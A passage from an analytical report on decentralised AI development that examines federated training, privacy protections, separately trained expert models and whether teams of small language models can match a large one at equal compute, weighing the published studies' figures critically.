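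These rates are low, and Shi and colleagues think they are close to the maximum for their data, since the models were trained on the mathematical documents three times. An attacker also needs to know how a document begins. But 0.7% of 100,000 patient records would be 700 records, and the opening of a standard form is easy to guess.

### Hiding the updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total of all updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the earlier example, the hospitals' changes multiplied by their shares are −0.060 for A, −0.012 for B and +0.020 for C. Suppose that A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7:

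| Hospital | Real contribution | Masks | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.060 | + 5 − 2 | 2.940 |
| B | −0.012 | − 5 + 7 | 1.988 |
| C | +0.020 | + 2 − 7 | −4.980 |
| Total | −0.052 | 0 | −0.052 |

The server adds −0.052 to the old value of 1.00 and gets 0.948, as before. Apart from rounding, the model loses no accuracy. The participants have to send extra messages, and they need a way to recover if one of them drops out mid-round and leaves masks that don't cancel.

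Secure aggregation protects less in small groups. Hospitals A and B could together subtract their own contributions from the total and work out C's. The total and the finished model can also leak information about the underlying data. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from screening individual updates, so a project that admits strangers can't easily combine it with a check like Gauntlet, which scored each update in the Covenant run.

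### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result, however they attack it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and ε is the privacy budget. With ε = 1, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, which promises very little. A claim that a model is differentially private therefore means little without the value of ε.

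To hide any one record's contribution, the training software limits the length of each record's gradient to some maximum C, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise whose typical size is a fixed multiple of C. Dividing the total by the number of records also shrinks the noise, so the noise is ten times larger in an average over 100 records than in one over 1,000. A small clinic therefore loses more accuracy than a large hospital for the same protection, unless it uses bigger batches, which take more computing.

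Sometimes the owner itself needs protection, such as a company that doesn't want its rivals to learn anything from its part in the project. The noise then has to hide a participant's whole update. That noise nearly disappears when averaged across a million phones, but with three hospitals it is at least as large as one hospital's entire contribution, and the joint model may learn little.

Nobody can yet say reliably how much this reduces accuracy in a large federation. Kotevska and colleagues warn that the loss can be substantial, and that researchers have demonstrated the better methods only in controlled settings, not on large deployed systems. Jiang and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary fine-tuning, where large models have performed surprisingly well despite the noise. They suspect that the noise will do more harm when models learn from preferences, because the gradient is then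 the difference between two similar quantities, which makes it weaker and easier for noise to obscure.

### Three weapons laboratories and a Llama model

Pooling data is especially hard for the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, but they have built a federated system that trains one language model on data at all three. According to Kotevska and colleagues, each site trains on its own machines, which include Livermore's El Capitan, the world's second-fastest supercomputer in June 2026. Only model weights pass between the sites.

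The laboratories tested the system on Llama 3 models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using scientific papers published after Meta finished collecting data for those models. They then moved the system to larger classified machines and trained on proprietary data from all three sites.

The project shows that very cautious institutions will accept federated training, but it is weaker evidence about model quality. In the open tests, the laboratories divided the papers evenly, so the three datasets were similar and there was little risk of drift. The results Kotevska and colleagues report are for speed, which rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32.

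The laboratories also continued training Llama, a model that Meta had built centrally. The federation added knowledge to it, but depended on a company having trained a large model and released the weights.

Much of the trouble was practical. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes, and the server that averaged the copies ran on shared machines that weren't built for such a load. In the project with four supercomputers, the main run had reserved time at every site, but smaller jobs sent through the normal queues could spend longer waiting than training. The researchers responded with FedQueue, a method that plans around expected delays. In simulations, it reached its target 60% faster than the older methods.

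Kotevska and colleagues conclude that federations most often fail for lack of coordination between people and institutions. In health care and other regulated fields, contracts and approvals can determine how fast the work moves. The people who look after the data also have little reason to share it, because the credit goes to the researchers who use it.

### Federated pre-training from scratch

To avoid depending on a company's base model, a federation has to pre-train its own. The best-documented attempt is *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the University of Cambridge and the start-up Flower Labs. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch. For the largest, they used four groups of eight H100 GPUs in Utah, Texas, Quebec and the Indian state of Maharashtra, with a server in England.

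They compared this with ordinary training over the same kind of slow connection, at 10 gigabits per second. The table gives the hours that each method needed to reach the same quality:

| Parameters | Computing, federated | Computing, ordinary | Ratio | Total, federated | Total, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 18.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 18.0 | 26.7 |
| 3 billion | 25.1 | 16.1 | 1.6 | 25.2 | 56.6 |
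| 7 billion | 95.5 | 50.7 | 1.9 | 95.6 | 147.9 |

The federated runs finished sooner because ordinary training spent most of its time communicating. In a data centre, where communication takes little time, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter run would have finished in little more than 51 hours. A group whose computers are already scattered would choose the federated method, but it would use nearly twice as many computing hours as a company with one cluster.

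Sani and colleagues also report that, with the same computational resources, their 7-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 13.8, compared with 16.6 for ordinary training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. This result is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 1.9 in the table unless "the same resources" includes the slow connection. It doesn't show that federated training makes better use of each chip.

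The runs were also short. If an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the reported hours and chip efficiency imply that the largest federated model was trained with roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on about 19 billion tokens. Covenant-72B used about 600 times as much compute.

More importantly for data owners, every participant in the main runs had the same kind of data, because Sani and colleagues split one collection of web text at random. In separate tests they gave participants different sources, such as academic papers, Wikipedia and novels. When everyone took part in every round, training went about as smoothly as it did with similar data, although adding participants saved less time. When only some took part in each round, as should be expected in a real federation, progress became much more erratic.

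Later work hasn't gone much further in scale. Flower (2025) announced a new version of Photon, its own system, and called it the state of the art in decentralized pre-training. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues reported preliminary training runs of GPT-2 Medium and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model across several universities. Training was stable, but both models are very small by current standards.

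The obstacles that Luo and colleagues describe explain why progress is slow. Universities own different generations of chips, and mixing their number formats can introduce unnoticed errors. University firewalls also block incoming connections, so they had every site connect outwards to a cloud server.

Careful comparisons of federated and central pre-training use even smaller models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) studied a model with 16 million parameters and left open whether its findings hold for much larger ones. For now, an organisation that wants a capable model trained on closed data has to start from a base model that someone else has trained.

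### Training specialists apart

If the owners agree to start from the same base model, they don't have to stay in contact while they train. Each can turn its copy into a specialist and deliver it when it is ready. Differences between the owners' data then become useful, because a router can send each token to the specialist trained on the relevant subject.

The current methods derive directly from Branch-Train-Mix, published in 2024. It trains copies of one model on different subjects, then combines them into a mixture of experts. It keeps each copy's feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time, as a separate expert and averages the remaining parts, including the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other. The combined model then needs a further training stage on all the datasets together, which trains the router and adjusts the merged parts to work with each other. Owners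 who can't pool their data therefore can't use this method.

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, lets organisations build a joint model without pooling their data. The developers first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then builds a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains only the other expert. Because all the new experts are trained alongside the same frozen one, they also work fairly well with each other.

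The router needs no pooled data either. It gives expert i the score

score<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>

where x is the list of numbers that represents the current token inside the model, and r<sub>i</sub> is a similar list that describes the owner's documents. The product is large when the token resembles those documents. The owner computes the first version of r<sub>i</sub> from a sample of its own text and refines it during training. The last term, b<sub>i</sub>, is negative. Each expert has competed only against the public one, so without this handicap it would claim too many tokens once other owners' experts joined.

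Shi and colleagues compared the result with several alternatives, using public web text and three simulated closed datasets of mathematics, code and educational text. The scores are averages over 24 tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-Mix, with the last stage on public text only | 40.0 |
| Branch-train-merge | 43.4 |
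| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled mixture of experts, equal training compute, half the data | 46.3 |
| Pooled mixture of experts, twice the training compute, all the data | 51.5 |

With seven closed datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement as 41%, but these averages differ by only 24%. Mathematics and code account for about half of the rise. The public model was very weak at both, scoring 1.1 on code compared with FlexOlmo's 17.2. One would expect this pattern if the benefit comes from data that the public model lacked.

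Owners can also withdraw. If the newspapers leave, the others delete the news expert. In the published test, this made the model noticeably worse only at news writing. Federated averaging doesn't allow such clean removal because it spreads every owner's influence through all the weights. However, the project can delete the expert only from copies it controls, so anyone who has already downloaded the full model can keep using it.

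Two papers build on this design. *FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps the public expert at full size and lets owners contribute much smaller ones, and *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the modular approach to post-training.

### KALAVAI and the value of joining

FlexOlmo shows that separately trained experts can be combined into one model. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) examines how much the participants gain, and includes comparisons that weaken his case.

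A coordinator gives everyone the same base model, and each contributor trains a full copy on its own subject. All the copies then run side by side. For each token, a small router gives specialist i a share g<sub>i</sub>, and the fused model adds up the specialists' scores for the next token:

fused scores = g<sub>1</sub>l<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>l<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>N</sub>l<sub>N</sub>

where l<sub>i</sub> is specialist i's list of scores, one for every possible next token. In the main experiment, Kumaresan trained specialists in code, science and fiction from a base with 410 million parameters. He also trained one model of the same size on all three subjects, with as much compute as the three specialists together. The table gives the loss on each subject:

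| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Code specialist | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 | 2.588 |
| Science specialist | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 | 2.597 |
| Fiction specialist | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| Fused model | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |
| One model, pooled data | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |

The fused model's average loss is 7.7% lower than that of the best specialist, which was trained on fiction. But two thirds of that specialist's average comes from subjects it wasn't trained on. The model trained on pooled data has an average loss 7.3% lower than the specialist's. Nearly all of the fused model's gain therefore comes from covering three subjects instead of one, and its loss is only 0.5% lower than the pooled model's.

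On each subject, the fused model does exactly as well as the specialist in that subject, so a contributor who only asks about its own field gains nothing by joining. The pooled model did better on fiction than the fiction specialist, which shows that learning from other subjects can help, but fusing specialists forgoes that benefit. Three hospitals with similar patients would also gain little from KALAVAI, because their specialists would have learned much the same things, and they would do better to average their models.

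The same applies to the paper's most impressive result. A specialist trained on Yoruba, a West African language, cut the perplexity on Yoruba text from 41.9 to 7.7, and the fused model also reached 7.7. Yoruba speakers could therefore have had this large gain from their own specialist. In one of three repetitions, the router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, leaving the fused model's perplexity at 41.5.

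Other details of Kumaresan's study make the method less promising. He simulated all the contributors on single machines. The router needs a small set of examples from every subject, so contributors still have to share or find some data. The lower loss also led to little improvement on practical tests. With 1 billion parameters, the fused model averaged 49.6% on a set of benchmarks and the base model 50.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

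### The price of running every specialist

The fused model has to run all its specialists for every token. Kumaresan found that a model with three specialists took 2.9 times as long to respond as the base model at 410 million parameters, and 3.4 times as long at 1 billion. Each added specialist requires more computing and memory, so his largest test, with 20 specialists, needs about 20 times as much of both as a single specialist.

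To reduce computation, Kumaresan tried using only the chosen specialist in the smaller model. The loss rose from 2.57 to 3.11, which was worse than the base, even though the router nearly always gives that specialist more than 99% of the share. The router still picked the same specialists, so poor choices weren't the cause. One of Kumaresan's hypotheses is that the other specialists add something useful even with their tiny shares.

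A group that pays three times as much to run its model could also consider a model three times as large. Kumaresan tested one with 1.4 billion parameters, about 3.5 times the size of each specialist, trained on the pooled data. It beat the best specialist by 10.9%, compared with 7.7% for the fused model, at roughly the same running cost. It also took more compute to train, so the comparison isn't entirely equal.

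FlexOlmo takes less computing to run because it activates only four of its eight experts, though that still means 20 billion active parameters, against 7 billion in the public model. It is also the best argument that separate training can be more efficient. A FlexOlmo with three experts averaged 52.8, while Ai2's ordinary OLMo 2 averaged 49.8, when both started from the same partly trained model and used the same training compute. However, the FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computing per token in use. Ai2 also held all the data for both models, so a single company could use the same method.

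A federation's advantage over a company is therefore its closed data, and the size of that advantage depends on how much those data add to a good base model. KALAVAI gives some reason for caution. Fusion improved on the best specialist by 8.8% when the 1-billion-parameter base was taken from early in its pre-training, but by 0.4% when the same base was fully trained.

Prospective members can check this before they sign any contracts. Each trains a copy of the base on its own records and measures how far the loss falls on records it held back. From six experiments, Kumaresan estimates that

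gain from joining ≈ 0.82 × average fall in loss − 2.72

with both in per cent. The formula is rough. It predicts 10.1% for the main experiment, which gained 7.7%, and also 10.1% for the group of 20, which gained 16.7%. But it gives a useful warning at the low end. If training on their own records lowers the members' losses by less than about 3.3%, the base already knows most of what they could teach it, and joining their specialists is unlikely to be worth the trouble.

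## Can a group of small models match one large model?

Owners of small models can also keep them separate and use them together only when someone asks a question or sets a task. Such a group often does better than any of its members. Whether the group can replace a large model is less clear, because many experiments give it several times as much computation as the single model they compare it with.

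### How separate models work together

Owners can combine their models in several ways. A router picks a model, and an orchestrator divides the work among helpers, called sub-agents. A cascade is a form of routing that tries a cheap model first and uses a larger one only if the answer looks unreliable. Models can also vote, so that the most common answer wins, or debate, with each one revising its answer after receiving the others'.

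*A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes dozens of systems built on such ideas. In one, several small clinical models vote on pathology reports and GPT-4 checks the outcome. In another, HuggingGPT, GPT-3.5 plans a task and assigns the parts to small models for images and text. Both systems still need a large model for the small ones to assist, so neither shows how to do without it.

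### When voting helps

Suppose that five models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If each of the five models is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation shows that a majority vote is right only 16% of the time, which is worse than using one model. Voting does less harm when a question has many possible wrong answers. At least two of the five models will be right 47% of the time, and two correct votes are enough to win if the wrong answers all differ.

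The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, and *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a reason to use many models instead of one. But the theorem assumes that mistakes are independent, and language models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose all five models get the same 20% of questions wrong, and each independently gets 87.5% of the rest right. Each model is still right 70% of the time, but the majority vote is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise that above 80%.

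Voting also works badly when the models differ in strength. If a model that is right 83% of the time votes with two that are right half the time, the majority is right only 67% of the time. Something similar seems to have happened in *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 ways of combining models on 11 sets of questions. It used one group of three specialist models and another of three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. On mathematics, the best general model scored 83.4% alone, but a vote among all three general models scored 65.8%.

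Across all the methods tested, the combined system beat the best single member in 61.0% of settings. This is fair evidence that cooperation can help, but the most successful methods did more than combine finished answers. One of these, Model Swarms, raised the specialists' average score from 0.55 to 0.73 by searching for better model weights, using practice questions from the same benchmarks. The best single model got no such tuning, so some of the gain may come from the tuning rather than from cooperation. When models only criticised and revised each other's answers, the average score fell in both groups.

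In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the number of models at eight and changed only how many of them were different. Eight copies of one model did worst, and results improved as the group became more varied. This is probably the best evidence that models from several owners can offer something that copies of one model can't.

### Routing and Expert Orchestration

Routing avoids the problem of weak models outvoting a strong one, provided the router has accurate information about each model's strengths. Quirke and colleagues want to build a market on this idea, which they call Expert Orchestration. Independent "judges", mostly models themselves, would rate thousands of existing models on qualities that users care about, such as factual accuracy or legal soundness. Routers would use these ratings to send each question, or part of a question, to the most suitable model. A small developer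 could then win users with a model that is the best at one thing, without building a complete chatbot.

Several routers have performed well in published studies. CARROT predicts the cost and quality of each model's answer before any model runs, and on a public benchmark it scored higher than any single model across a range of costs. FrugalGPT, a cascade that tries models one after another, kept quality similar while reducing cost by a factor of up to 2.4. But there is also evidence that a cascade's quality is limited by the judge that decides when to stop.

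In MoCo's tests, the results depended heavily on the router. The best of the three general models solved 61% of the coding problems on its own. Two routers raised this to 75% and 79%, while a third, which Feng and colleagues had trained for the purpose, lowered it to 54%.

A router that sends each question to one model can't produce a better answer than the best model on its list. If a frontier model is the best at most hard questions, the router has to include it. Quirke and colleagues accept this, since they want to combine frontier models with specialists and expect many of the specialists to be adaptations of large general models. Their proposal would therefore add more models but still need the frontier ones. Six of the ten researchers work at Martian, a start-up that develops routers, so the proposal also has a commercial side.

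Quirke and colleagues support their case with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others. That person gains because their time is limited, but a company can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow. The argument therefore applies to models only to the extent that the best one is expensive to run.

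### How much a perfect choice of model could gain

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, estimate what a group could achieve if something always chose the right member. They measured how well 71 open-weight models, from families such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, predict a set of texts. For each text, an imaginary "oracle" then picks the model with the lowest loss. Lu and colleagues looked for the groups that do best for their total size and fitted a curve to them, and did the same for single models:

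single model: loss = 1.11 / P<sup>0.358</sup> + 2.21

group with an oracle: loss = 2.02 / P<sup>0.350</sup> + 1.25

where P is the total number of parameters in billions. At 70 billion parameters, the formulas give 2.45 for one model and 1.71 for a group. As P grows, the first term disappears and leaves a floor of 2.21 for single models and 1.25 for groups. Lu and colleagues conclude that groups can reach a quality of prediction that no single model can, however large it is.

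An obvious objection is that the oracle relies on hindsight, since it picks a model after seeing how well each one did. Lu and colleagues themselves say that no real system could do this. But for this particular measure, a simple mixture gets almost as far. Let the K models in a group have equal shares in predicting a whole text x:

p<sub>mix</sub>(x) = (p<sub>1</sub>(x) + p<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + p<sub>K</sub>(x)) / K

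This is at least 1/K of the probability that the best model gives to the text. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability,

loss<sub>mix</sub>(x) ≤ loss<sub>best</sub>(x) + ln K.

For 71 models, ln K is about 4.3 for the entire text, or 0.004 per token if the text has 1,000 tokens. No one has to guess the best model in advance, because the mixture gives more weight to the models that have predicted the text well so far. The mixture stays this close to the oracle because the formal definition has the oracle choose once per text. If the oracle chose again for every token, the mixture could fall behind by up to ln K on each token.

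The study has more serious weaknesses than its use of hindsight. Every model in the mixture has to process the text, so a group with 70 billion parameters in total saves no computation over an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model. The floor for single models is extrapolated from just 12 models, those that no smaller model in the collection could match. The fitted floor for pairs from the same family is 2.23, slightly above that for single models. Adding a second model can never raise an oracle's loss, so this is a small sign that the fitted floors are inexact.

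A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that a group can solve harder problems. In Kumaresan's experiments with joined specialists, the loss fell but scores on practical tests hardly changed. Some of the gap in Lu and colleagues' results could even come from models that were trained on particular test texts, which would make them look like experts on those texts.

Pairs of models from different families had a fitted floor of 2.04, lower than the 2.23 for pairs from the same family. Ten organisations that adapt the same company's open weights may therefore gain less from cooperating than ten that start from different models.

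### Small agents with an orchestrator

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestration directly. The orchestrator could call on three sub-agents, one to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. The sub-agents reported only to the orchestrator, which worked from a short summary of earlier steps rather than the full record. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

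One of the questions was which castle is in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, an 8-billion-parameter model answered the Tower of London. With the web searcher, it took several attempts to identify the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and then identified the castle as Casa Loma.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks. GAIA has practical questions that often need web searches or attached files, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, AIME is a mathematics competition, and MuSiQue has questions like the one about the castle. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard academic questions. "Thinking" means a model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

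| System | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model alone, with tools and thinking | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B team, no thinking | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| 8B team, orchestrator thinking | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 32B model alone, with tools and thinking | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

The 8B team tied with a model four times its size on GAIA and beat it on AIME. It was also faster, taking 8.5 seconds per question against the large model's 34.3 on the same two GPUs, so its results don't come from using more compute.

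However, teamwork explains less of these results than it seems to. On GAIA's 165 questions, the team answered 38 correctly and the 8B model alone answered 36. On AIME, the thinking orchestrator never called a sub-agent, so its score came from one small model working alone. The way the system organised its notes helped there. Removing the structured summary lowered the score from 55.0 to 36.7, whereas removing the coding sub-agent raised it to 60.0. AIME also had only 60 problems, so the lead over the large model is six problems.

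The orchestrator mattered far more than the sub-agents. Enabling thinking in the orchestrator raised the GAIA score from 12.7 to 23.0, while enabling it only in the sub-agents raised the score to 15.8. With a thinking orchestrator, the sub-agents' size made almost no difference, as the score was 23.0 with sub-agents of 1.7 or 8 billion parameters and 23.6 with sub-agents of 32 billion. A larger orchestrator brought only moderate gains. Ngo expected the coordinator of a group of services to need the broadest abilities. These results partly support him, but they suggest that the coordinator doesn't have to be very large for such tasks.

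Żywot and colleagues did not test a frontier model, and both the 8B team and the 32B model answered fewer than a quarter of the GAIA questions correctly. Matching a 32B model is useful, but the best available models are far more capable.

### Long tasks and the cost of coordination

Many useful tasks take dozens of steps, and a single uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps with a probability of

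0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If any mistake ruins a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task 36% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. A large model that is only slightly more reliable at each step can therefore be far better at a long task. Small models can make up for this by checking each other's work. If five independent models, each right 95% of the time, took a majority vote on every step, they would complete the task 98% of the time. But real models share some mistakes, and handing work from one to another creates new ones.

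Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every agent had the same tools and instructions. A single agent got more rounds of work to make up for working without a team. Some teams had an orchestrator, some discussed the task as equals, and some combined the two. In the rest, the agents worked separately, and a program then joined their outputs without comparing them.

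The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team did relative to a single agent:

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

An orchestrated team of agents raised the success rate from 35% to 63% in financial analysis, which splits easily into parts that different agents can do at the same time. Planning in Minecraft doesn't split up this way. To make a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents then used up effort that the task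 needed.

Teams tended to perform worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks alone. The office tasks were an exception, since a single agent scored 63% and the best team still did slightly better. If this tendency holds, teams will become less useful as models improve, and today's models are considerably stronger than those in the study. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because they rest on only 20 tasks per combination.

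Kim and colleagues report that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

A simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, suggests why strong models gain less from discussion. Suppose that in each round of debate a share a of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one, and a share b of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. Debate then lowers accuracy whenever it starts above

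a / (a + b).

If agents correct 20% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones in each round of debate, accuracy rises when it starts below 67% and falls when it starts above. Agents that start at 80% gain four percentage points from corrections in the first round but lose eight from abandoned right answers. These shares won't be exactly constant in real debates, but the calculation shows that the same discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

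Models can fail together even at a task that each could do alone. For *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models small mazes. Each model first tried to solve a maze alone, with either the full map or two partial maps that each hid a different half of the squares. It then had to solve the maze with a second copy of itself. Each copy had one of the partial maps, and the two had to agree on every move.

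Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, and small models distilled from larger ones declined the most, which is a problem for groups that rely on them. One pair failed because the first agent gave positions as row and column while the second read them as column and row. A weak partner also held back a strong one. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the pair covered 77% of the route if o3 opened the conversation and 62% if the smaller model did. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the work of two weak models, because it set out a clear coordinate system.

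These were 2025 models, and better training could narrow the gap. Shared communication rules would also help, though Davidson and colleagues doubt that anyone could impose them on agents with many different owners.

### The comparison at equal compute

Most of these experiments leave out the most important comparison, which is with a large model that also uses extra compute. Its owner can run it several times and take the most common answer, let it reason for longer, or run several copies as a team. A fair test gives the group and the large model the same total compute and lets both use it as well as they can.

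Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a rule. Cooperation wasn't worthwhile if the group loses to a rival that used no more compute, and a win counts only if the rival used at least as much compute as the group.

One of the studies he re-examined illustrates the first part. It tested debates between five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five agents' opening answers 74.7%. Every debate had to produce those opening answers anyway, so the discussion took extra computation and made the result less accurate than the vote.

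Debate costs more than one might expect, because agents have to process each other's answers. With K agents and T rounds, the cost in ordinary single attempts is

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the answer's share of all the tokens in one attempt, counting both the question and the answer. For five agents, two rounds and an r of one half, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. The debate should therefore beat a vote among 20 attempts by a single agent, not just one attempt.

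Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 published comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt and which also reported a result for repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did no better than the repeated attempts. Across all the comparisons with repeated attempts or a matched budget, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. In his own experiment with an open-weight model, debate did not beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

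*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports a similar result for questions that require linking several facts. With the same number of reasoning tokens, a single agent did at least as well as a team. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in some cases, such as when a single agent can't make good use of its whole input or when the team is allowed more computation.

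Both studies explain this with information theory. If every agent has the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer beyond what that evidence contains. Discussion may still help them use the evidence better, but letting one agent think for longer may also do this.

The argument no longer applies when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three organisations each know one digit, either 0 or 1, and want to find out whether the sum is odd. If only two share their digits, they learn nothing about the answer, but all three together can work it out. Hospitals that can't pool their records are in a somewhat similar position, and a clumsy exchange may be the only one available to them. Current models may be too poor at such exchanges to benefit much. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence between agents, their debates scored below 25%, the score expected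 from guessing among four options.

The table shows how close each study comes to a fair test:

| Study | What it compares | Equal compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | A team and a single agent | Yes, in reasoning tokens |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, own experiment | Debate and a vote among one model's attempts | Yes, in total tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | Teams and a single agent with more rounds | Roughly, in the maximum number of rounds |
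| Żywot and colleagues | An 8B team and a 32B model | No, the large model took four times as long |
| Feng and colleagues | Three models and the best of the three | No, except in the test with eight models |
| Lu and colleagues | A group with an oracle and single models | Equal total parameters, but no working system |
| Davidson and colleagues | A pair with half a map each and one model with both halves | No |

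The studies that come closest to equal compute test whether several agents beat one, not whether small models beat a large one. Żywot and colleagues come closest to testing the latter, and their team of small models did well on less compute. To settle the question, they would have to give both sides the same budget, which would allow the team about four attempts for each attempt by the larger model. None of these studies gives several independently developed small models and a frontier model the same budget on hard tasks. The small models could have an advantage in such a test because they differ from each other, while repeated attempts by one model are likely to have more mistakes in common.

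### Tasks that no member can do

Neither a vote nor a router can help with a question that none of the models can answer. Feng and colleagues report that combined systems can sometimes solve problems that no member had solved alone, which they call "collaborative emergence". With their three specialists, combined systems solved on average 18.5% of these problems.

Some of this may be luck, because the models' answers were partly random. Suppose three models each solve a problem in one attempt out of five. All three fail 51% of the time, and at least one would then succeed on a second attempt 49% of the time. To show that a problem is beyond all the members, researchers would have to give each one many attempts on its own. Some of the combined systems had also received further training, so their members were no longer the same models that had failed.

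A group can more dependably outperform its members by splitting a task into parts, as with the castle in Toronto. This works as long as someone can find a split where at least one member can do each part. On Humanity's Last Exam, where such splits are rare, the 8B team answered 8 of 200 questions correctly and the 32B model answered 13.

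## Which path is cheaper, and who would pay?

A small model usually costs much less to run than a large one, but its abilities may have been very expensive to create. Many small models learned from a large one that another company had paid to train. Comparing the cost of many small models with that of a few very large ones therefore requires separating the cost of creating a capability from the cost of using it, and identifying who pays for each.

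### What small models save in use

Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that AI agents should use small models for most of their work and large ones only when needed. They define small models as those that run fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters.

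One paper claims that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, citing a survey and several blog posts rather than its own measurements. The larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters and need roughly that many times as much computation per token, which is close to the claimed difference in cost.

But many large models are now mixtures of experts, which weakens the comparison. Trinity Large, for example, has only 13 billion active parameters, less than twice as many as the small model. It still needs enough memory for all 400 billion of its parameters, so the difference in price is bigger than the difference in computation, but the price difference may be well below tenfold.

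Belcak and colleagues also estimated what share of large-model calls a small model could take over in three open-source agents. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer. Open Operator automates workflows, and Cradle operates programs through screenshots and simulated clicks. They listed each agent's uses of its language model and judged which ones a specialised small model could handle. Their estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, 40% for Open Operator and 70% for Cradle. They didn't test the agents with small models, so these figures are informed guesses.

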